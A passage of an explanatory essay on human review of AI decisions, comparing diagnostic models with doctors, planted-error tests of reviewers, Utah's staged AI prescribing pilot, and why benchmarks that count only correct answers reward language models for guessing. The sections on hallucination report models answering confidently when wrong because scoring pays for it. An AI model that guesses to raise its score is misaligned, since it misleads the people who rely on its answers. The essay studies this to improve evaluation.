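Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to depart from a machine's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that the evidence, which a later section examines, shows people are mostly unable to do what these policies require.

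If he is right, the policies fail to catch errors and also legitimize systems that an agency could not otherwise defend, because officials can answer any complaint about accuracy by pointing to the person who checks. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, although its seller kept the formula secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disregard the score and required written warnings about its limitations, but it had no measurement of how well judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

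Green also argues that oversight shifts blame. Suppose the hospital gives its doctors two minutes per summary, and one doctor approves the 5 mg. The file will show that a qualified professional reviewed the dose, but not who set the two-minute limit or that the software company knew how often its product got doses wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the operator of an automated system can protect the system and its makers by taking the blame.

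Companies may also treat oversight as a formality. A compliance article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, says too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once someone is checking.

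Green's argument is strongest for the systems he mainly had in mind, such as risk scores. A judge who sees a high score can't look up whether the defendant will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet. A doctor, however, can check a dose in a summary by opening the page that has the right one. Language models also produce plenty of output that is more like a risk score, such as advice on whether a child is safe at home, and his objection fully applies to that output.

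### Testing the reviewer

Defenders of human review can answer that Green has shown what happens when institutions assume that it works. Institutions could instead design the review, measure how well it works, and refuse to rely on it if it fails. Airports already test security officers with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the officer notices them.

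A hospital could plant 100 summaries with known dose errors among the real ones, and block any that a doctor approves from reaching a patient. Suppose the doctors catch 75. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 83%. If 4% of the hospital's real summaries contain a serious dose error before review, about 0.7% to 1.4% would still contain one afterward. That is far above the 0.1% the hospital would accept, so it would know it needed another check or a better model.

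The test should also include correct summaries, because reviewers sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. If *e* is the model's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils, then

errors acted on = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a model is wrong in 4% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 75% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers. Review then reduces the error rate from 4% to 2.9%. If a better model is wrong in only 0.4% of cases and the reviewer behaves as before, review raises the error rate to 2.1%. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 2.6% of cases. The power to override is therefore worth less as the model improves, unless the reviewer also gets better at leaving correct answers alone.

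Planted errors are an imperfect test because they resemble mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and doctors who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts. Even so, defenders of human review who accept such testing concede much of Green's case. They accept his proposal that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, though they can still dispute his proposal that the public should then be able to review and reject the agencies' justification.

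None of the rules in the table, as written, requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. The contract example in the ABA's opinion comes closest, but the lawyer in it tests the model rather than her own ability to catch its errors.

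## The case for judging them by results against people

A third camp would compare how often decisions go wrong with the model and without it, which is simpler than measuring how many errors a reviewer catches. They argue that somebody has to decide either way. The hypothetical hospital can't send thirty patients home each day without summaries, so if it refuses the model, its doctors will write them. The model's summaries, when independently checked, had serious dose errors half as often as the doctors' own. Refusing the model would therefore send 25 more patients in every 10,000 home with a dangerous dose, and no inquiry would trace their injuries to that refusal.

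Judging by results can also rule a model out. When the checks were fully correlated, the model doubled the doctors' error rate, so anyone who judges by results should reject it in that case, however well it did in exams.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about their patients with those of simple statistical formulas. He judged the formulas by their accuracy, without requiring them to recognize their own mistakes, and found that they usually did at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

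### How well doctors know when they are wrong

Doctors can be wrong without giving any warning, which is the cautious camp's objection to models. In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder, and asked how confident they were in each diagnosis. The physicians got 55% of the easier cases right and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they asked for, which made them less likely to discover a mistake.

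Real patients provide similar evidence. A 2008 review by Eta Berner and Mark Graber describes a study of 126 people who died in intensive care and had autopsies. When the doctors had been completely certain of the diagnosis, the autopsy contradicted it in 40% of cases. Patients who die and have an autopsy are probably harder to diagnose than most, so this isn't a typical error rate. Still, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people in the United States each year.

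If a hospital excluded everyone who couldn't identify their own mistakes, it would have few people left to diagnose its hardest cases. But doctors can also find out they were wrong when a patient comes back sicker or a nurse questions a dose. A written test removes these safeguards, and a model has them only if somebody builds them around it. It is therefore more informative to compare how doctors and models work in practice, including their safeguards, than to compare a doctor and a model in isolation.

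### How Microsoft compared its system with doctors

The best-known comparison with people appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. It tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

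Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more ordinary emergency cases from hospital records. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the procedure. The doctor or AI system receives a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and supplies what is requested. If the record doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

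One patient kept falling, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, investigated nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right. Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Chinese report 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) gives the estimated costs of tests and visits for the journal cases:

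| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a limited budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Physicians with references | About 36% | $4,725 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. The panel of five roles adds about four percentage points, but it helps more by ordering fewer expensive tests. Models don't always keep testing costs down. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, in a different set of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. A comparison that counts only correct diagnoses can favor whoever orders the most tests, even though unnecessary tests add both expense and medical risk.

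An earlier version of the study was less fair to the doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), 21 generalists got 20% right working without references, which were withheld because an internet search might have led them to the published answers. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that doctors normally have textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues to consult. The *Science* study gave physicians references, which raised their score by 14 points but left them 47 points behind the system. It still compared the system with individual generalists, although a hospital would usually send such difficult cases to specialists.

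The emergency results challenge the cautious camp's own calculation. Under Chow's rule, the expected loss from referring a case includes the mistakes of the person who receives it. Suppose an error is again 200 times as bad as the time a referral takes. Counting that time as 1, referring an average emergency case to these physicians would have an expected loss of 1 + 0.53 × 200 = 107, compared with 0.20 × 200 = 40 for acting on the system's answer. If the physicians did no better on doubtful cases than on the rest, the system should refer a case only when its answer had more than a 53.5% chance of being wrong.

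### From simulated cases to real patients

A hospital shouldn't put those numbers straight into the rule, because a score on simulated cases doesn't measure the error rate on a ward. An emergency doctor can see that a patient is gray and sweating, but in a text conversation she has to ask. She may also care less about naming the disease than about deciding who needs a bed that night. The journal cases include no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, as Nori and colleagues acknowledged in 2025.

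Earlier comparisons were much less favorable to AI. In a 2025 meta-analysis in *npj Digital Medicine*, Hirotaka Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. The models averaged 52% accuracy, doing about as well as non-specialists but almost 16 percentage points worse than experts. Takita's team rated most of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because the test sets were small or because nobody could rule out that the models had seen the cases in training. Those models are several generations old, so the meta-analysis is mainly useful for showing how quickly the comparison has changed.

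Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The gap is 12 points, compared with 33 in Microsoft's emergency cases. The two studies used different models and scoring, but the difference is a reason not to treat either gap as fixed.

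Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. In Nairobi, Penda Health and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without an AI tool that commented on their decisions during almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. In a feasibility study at Beth Israel, 98 patients talked to Google's AMIE system before a clinic visit while a doctor supervised the conversation live. Microsoft plans to have patients at the same hospital talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, but hasn't announced a start date.

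### A correct diagnosis by an unsafe route

The final diagnosis is only one of many decisions during a hospital stay. A system that fails to recommend treatment on day one but recognizes a heart attack on day three would still pass a test that scores only the diagnosis.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 admissions to a Chinese heart department step by step. At each step, seven AI systems received only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Clinicians rated how much harm a sample of these recommendations could cause if followed. Among the stays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one recommendation that could cause moderate or severe harm.

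Even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the proprietary frontier model in the group, showed the pattern. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of stays, but 35% of those successful stays included a potentially harmful recommendation. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. The risk was slightly higher at discharge than at admission.

These findings are serious, but they don't show how the models compare with doctors, because Chen and colleagues didn't have doctors make the same decisions under the same conditions. Doctors also miss urgent treatments. The harm ratings are uncertain too. When ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

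Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone objects to a system's first error. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 25% of the errors. Explaining the problem and the right action fixed 74%, but a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem followed within two steps in 30% of these cases, compared with 20% when the system was told only to reconsider. Some systems seemed to keep applying the correction after new test results had made it outdated. A hospital that counts only corrected errors would miss these new problems.

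### Fewer errors, more harm

*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) compares models with doctors on potential harm. David Wu and colleagues took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and had experts rate how harmful each possible recommendation would be. The 31 models they tested made recommendations that carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and about three quarters of the harmful errors were omissions. The best models still scored almost 10 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians.

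That result is good evidence for judging by results, because it weighs errors by severity. A simple count can point the wrong way. Suppose doctors make 500 errors in 10,000 cases, of which 10 are severe, and a model makes 300, of which 30 are severe. If one severe error is as bad as 100 minor ones, the totals are

doctors: 490 + 10 × 100 = 1,490

model: 270 + 30 × 100 = 3,270

The model makes 40% fewer errors than people but does more than twice as much harm. It would do less harm than people only if a severe error were less than 11 times as bad as a minor one.

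Small studies can't detect this problem. In 325 cases, as many as in Microsoft's emergency set, the expected number of severe errors is 0.3 for these doctors and one for the model, so an evaluator could easily see none from either. A low failure rate is hard to prove with a clean test record for the same reason. People who judge by results only need to show that the model's rate of severe errors is no higher than the doctors', but both rates may be too low to measure in a few hundred cases.

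### Whether they fail on the same patients

Averages also conceal who gets hurt. Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts a model, it should have clinicians and the model assess the same cases separately, and then count how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
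| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians make 95 errors and the model makes 75. Replacing them with the model would therefore prevent 20 errors on balance, but it would do so by rescuing 80 patients and harming 60 others whose doctors would have been right. Those 60 might reasonably ask why the hospital discarded a correct judgment.

A clinician and a model together could make fewer errors than either alone. In the example, they disagree in all 140 cases where exactly one of them is wrong. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who works independently. If she picked the right answer in four out of five of these cases, 28 errors would remain. Adding the 15 shared errors gives 43, fewer than half of the clinicians' original 95. The model doesn't need to identify its own errors for this to work, because the disagreements show which cases to check.

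The 15 shared errors limit how much this can help. If the clinician and the model erred independently, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many. Cases that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Amoei and colleagues cite research on breast X-rays in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. They also cite a more encouraging comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other.

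Working together can remove this advantage. In another study they cite, of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Clinicians can also adopt a model's mistakes, so the clinician and the model each need to record an answer before seeing the other's.

Measuring precisely how often a clinician and a model make the same errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent failures. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published count of the errors shared by a hospital's own unaided clinicians and the model it was about to use.

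### Earning autonomy in Utah

Utah is judging AI systems by results, giving them more independence as their record grows. The state already let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

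The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which excludes isotretinoin pills, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. This restriction matters more than the number of patients. If the AI makes no errors in 100 prescriptions, its true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable when a mistake usually means irritated skin and a few lost weeks, but not for blood thinners. A state that extended the scheme to more dangerous drugs would need stages longer than the current 100 and 500 patients.

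The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect whether the system gets worse. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 2%. She would need more than seven weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. It would help to check a larger sample immediately after each update, and to return to the first stage whenever the company changes the underlying model.

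A physician's approval shows only that she found the AI's choice acceptable, not that patients do as well as they would with a doctor. Utah could learn more from the same 100 patients if the physician wrote down her own prescription before seeing the AI's. This would take a few extra minutes per patient and produce the paired record that Amoei and colleagues want.

### What a fair comparison needs

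A fair comparison starts with whoever would otherwise make the decision. For a difficult case at a large hospital, that is a team of specialists. In a rural district it may be a single nurse, and some patients would wait three months to see anyone. A model that is worse than the specialists could still be much better than waiting, so the same model could be fit for use in one place and not in another.

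The people compared with the model should have the tools they normally use, and the model should receive the messy records it would get in practice. The test should include healthy patients too. Scorers shouldn't know whether a person or the model made each decision, and they should count any harm done along the way as well as whether the final answer was right. If the hospital intends to have doctors review the model's work, it should test the doctors and model together.

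The most convincing design assigns patients at random to care with or without the model and compares their outcomes. Suppose the hypothetical hospital wants to confirm that the model cuts serious dose errors from one in 200 to one in 400. It would need about 9,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. At thirty discharges a day, enrolling them would take more than 20 months, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Ten such hospitals could finish in about two months.

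A hospital can find out whether a patient bled, but a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this with records from New York City, where strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They used the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. They estimated that an algorithm, which was not a language model, could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people. But their method depended on judges disagreeing with one another. If every court followed the same model, researchers could no longer use those disagreements to check whether the model still did better than the judges.

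## Do models know when they do not know a fact?

People who judge a model only by its results don't need it to recognize its own limits, but this ability matters more to the other two camps. A model that answered "I don't know" when it was likely to be wrong would make the referrals that Chow's rule calls for and leave reviewers fewer errors to find. The ability is easiest to test with short factual questions, because their answers are usually either right or wrong.

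In the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked for context. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute such answers partly to how models first learn from text and partly to how developers score them afterwards.

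### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of training sentences, so a model can apply them to new sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing that a woman was a chemist from Leeds doesn't help anyone work out that she was born on March 9. If her birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can only guess one of 365 dates.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. The text could easily have left those 200 people out, which suggests that it did leave out many others. Turing estimated that the chance of the next mention being about someone new equals the share of one-off mentions, here 20%. A guess at a new person's birthday is wrong 364 times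 in 365. So if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, and the model gives a birthday as often as the text does, the model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

The birthday result is a special case of a more general theorem about sorting statements into true and false using the probabilities a model assigns to them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, if half the statements are true and half are false, the share of false statements the model generates is at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly. For birthdays that were not in its training data, the sorting is no better than chance, so half the statements are sorted wrongly. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of about 100%, which agrees with the near-certain error above.

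The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, and it still holds if the text includes many examples of people admitting ignorance, so cleaner data alone would not solve the problem. However, the theorem applies only to a model whose probabilities still roughly match its training text. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and later training can push a model some way in that direction. The theorem explains why false answers arise, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable in a finished product.

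It doesn't explain all of them either. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The wrong dose in the hypothetical hospital had yet another cause, because the correct figure was in the record the model was summarizing.

### Why guessing pays

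Later training should teach a model to decline when it lacks the answer. But developers choose between models and training methods partly by their test scores, and most tests count only correct answers. On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that test might score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing factual errors.

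They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini when both see only the question, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

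The bottom row is the best evidence here that a model can, to some extent, identify questions it would get wrong. When the instructions encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, and its wrong answers rose by 56 percentage points while its correct ones rose by only 6. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to answer. It had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but it should have declined many more, since over half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

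### Putting a price on a wrong answer

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *L*. A guess with a probability *q* of being right then earns, on average,

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

which is above zero only if

*q* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

For a model that is 60% sure of an answer, the best policy changes as the penalty rises:

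| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | Decline |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | Decline |

This is Chow's rule expressed as an exam scoring rule. If the hospital considers an error 200 times as bad as a referral, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is 199 points.

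Examiners have used such penalties for decades, but a language model usually isn't told about them. The same question calls for a guess in a pub quiz and a referral in a pharmacy, and its wording may not show which setting applies. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open-rubric* tests, which state the scoring rule alongside the question. Their instructions offer partial credit for declining to answer. A credit of 75% creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Testers can then vary the credit and see whether the model declines more often as the credit rises.

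In February 2026, researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They also tested a simple remedy for guessing, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. This works because an invented fact often changes between attempts. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a chatbot gives three different titles, all wrong, for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper.

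When the question did not state a scoring rule, the remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut its correct answers from 49% to 42%. The other three models also made fewer errors but lost some accuracy. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the remedy, even though it removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors. When the question did state the rule, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

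Stating the rule helped even without the remedy. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points per question when the rule was hidden and 0.22 when it was visible. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Those four models are no longer current, and the experiment used default settings instead of trying to compare them fairly. Asking a model twice also misses any mistake it makes both times, as the hospital's model might with the 5 mg.

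### What the newest models do

Recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual knowledge, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis says the current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without tools. In ordinary use, a model can often search for a fact, but it first has to recognize that it needs to.

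Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 after the company removed questions that had become too easy, reports three measures:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The last group includes wrong answers, partly correct answers and questions the model declined to answer. The hallucination rate is therefore not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, though people often read it that way.

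Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%, so when it doesn't know the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%. It must also know less than Fable, or at least answer less. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Argon can't have scored higher than that. Combined with its 4% rate, this caps its accuracy at about 65%. The table converts these figures into numbers of questions, with a second row for Argon in case its accuracy is much lower than the cap:

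| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,370 | 360 | 270 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 65% accurate | 1,950 | 42 | 1,008 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 40% accurate | 1,200 | 72 | 1,728 | 4% |
| A program that always declines | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 0% |

A user mainly wants to know how far to trust a model's answer. Excluding partly correct answers, about 13% of the answers Fable gives are wrong. For Argon, the figure is about 2% if its accuracy is 65%, and about 6% if its accuracy is 40%.

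Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. If Argon is 65% accurate, it overtakes Fable once the penalty exceeds about 1.3 times the reward for a correct answer. If Argon is 40% accurate, the penalty must exceed about 4 times the reward. Most high-consequence decisions warrant a penalty far above either figure, which favors Argon. But at the hospital's penalty of 199, both models would score worse than the program that always declines. They might be more careful if told about the penalty, as the older models were.

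### What a low rate can hide

The program in the bottom row has a perfect hallucination rate and is useless. Real models can come close to it. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. In mid-2026, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1% (Artificial Analysis). Models of this size know far fewer facts than Fable or Argon, so they can only get a rate this low by declining to answer most questions. A hospital that chose its model by hallucination rate alone might buy one that answered hardly any questions.

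A high hallucination rate can also mislead, because the rate can rise when a model learns more and makes no additional mistakes. If Anthropic taught Fable the answers to all 270 questions that it declined or got partly right, and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise to 88%. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 100%, because the 360 wrong answers would be the only ones left in the denominator.

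This quirk affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Fable would therefore lose more than a point for learning those 270 answers. Even so, including the hallucination rate in the index addresses one of Kalai and colleagues' complaints, that developers can ignore a separate hallucination test as long as the headline scores reward guessing.

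### How quickly the habit can change

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first for net score because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals. But it usually guessed when it did not have the correct answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that its hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4.

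Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of questions correctly on the same test, compared with 56% for the older model. But its net score was 33 instead of 16 (Artificial Analysis), which means that wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%. Google most likely trained the newer model to decline more often. This appears to have reduced correct answers by only one percentage point, far less than in Yona and colleagues' simulation. However, the newer model may also have learned new facts, and the correct answers it gained that way would offset some of those it now withholds.

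In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17% (Artificial Analysis). GPT-5.5's net score was only 20 (DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*), so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 86%.

Differences this large between leading models, and between two versions of one model, suggest that confident guessing is not built into the technology. A buyer can ask for a model that declines to answer more readily, which may not be the most knowledgeable one.

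### Questions from medicine and law

Most of these results concern questions that have an answer, but some questions in professional work have none. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Maxime Griot and colleagues used MetaMedQA to test twelve models on such questions. They started with multiple-choice questions of the kind used to license American doctors, added questions about an organ that doesn't exist, and removed the correct option from some of the original ones. The models could choose "none of the above" or say that they didn't know, but they usually gave a confident answer even when every specific option was wrong.

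Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about Fable or Argon. The design is still useful because it tests whether a model notices a faulty question. A doctor who asks for the adult dose of a drug licensed only for children needs the model to point out that the question is faulty. A model could do well on AA-Omniscience without having to do that.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a newer legal test that Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, goes beyond short answers. In each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 24 areas of law, a model reads a set of case documents and writes a memo, a deposition summary or a similar piece of work. One language model then flags statements that seem to contradict the documents or have no basis in them, and a second tries to show that each flag is mistaken. If any serious flag remains, the whole task scores zero. The check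 doesn't cover citations to cases and statutes, which have most often got lawyers into trouble.

This scoring penalizes invented facts severely but gives no credit for admitting a gap. Each task has 44 to 90 requirements, and the main score gives credit only when a judge finds that the work meets all of them. A memo that openly leaves one requirement unmet because the model couldn't establish a fact will normally score zero, the same as a memo that makes the fact up. A model that abandons an impossible task also scores zero. An invented fact might get past the judges, so the test keeps the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticized, even though it was designed to catch hallucinations. A secondary score allows one or two missed requirements but no serious hallucination, so a memo that admits a gap can still pass.

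Declining is also harder in a memo than in a quiz. On a one-line question, the model only has to decide whether to answer. A memo may contain a hundred statements, of which the documents support ninety-seven. A lawyer has no use for a memo that says only "I don't know". She needs the ninety-seven statements, with a visible gap in place of each of the other three. Argon's 4% rate on one-line questions is encouraging, but she can't infer from it how often she would get a memo like that.

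## Can models find mistakes in work they have finished?

One way to get such a memo would be to have the model finish a draft and then look for the three statements that the documents don't support. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it is easier to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to work out the factors of 8,633. If checking were also easier for language models, they could catch many of the errors they couldn't avoid making.

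### Asking for a second look

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some early experiments in which models seemed to find their own mistakes had depended on an answer key. The software compared each answer with the key and asked for another attempt only when the answer was wrong. Retrying therefore couldn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but someone who already has the key doesn't need the model.

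Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again, all without an answer key. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds of review. In their sample of 200 problems, errors rose from 9 to 22, so GPT-4 must have changed at least 13 correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76% to 38% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request to look for problems may have pushed the model toward one of them.

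The formula for a human reviewer who spoils correct answers also applies when a model reviews its own work. A model that is right 95.5% of the time gives about 21 correct answers for every wrong one, so a second look improves its accuracy only if the model is more than about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Some earlier studies also gave the model fuller instructions for the review than for the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues included those instructions in the original request for a writing task, the first attempt scored 82 out of 100, and the review lowered the score to 75.

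These models date from 2023. Many newer ones reason at length before answering and often go back over a step, so their first answer already includes some checking. The scores are out of date, but the researchers' explanation, that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct, is still worth testing.

### Rating finished code

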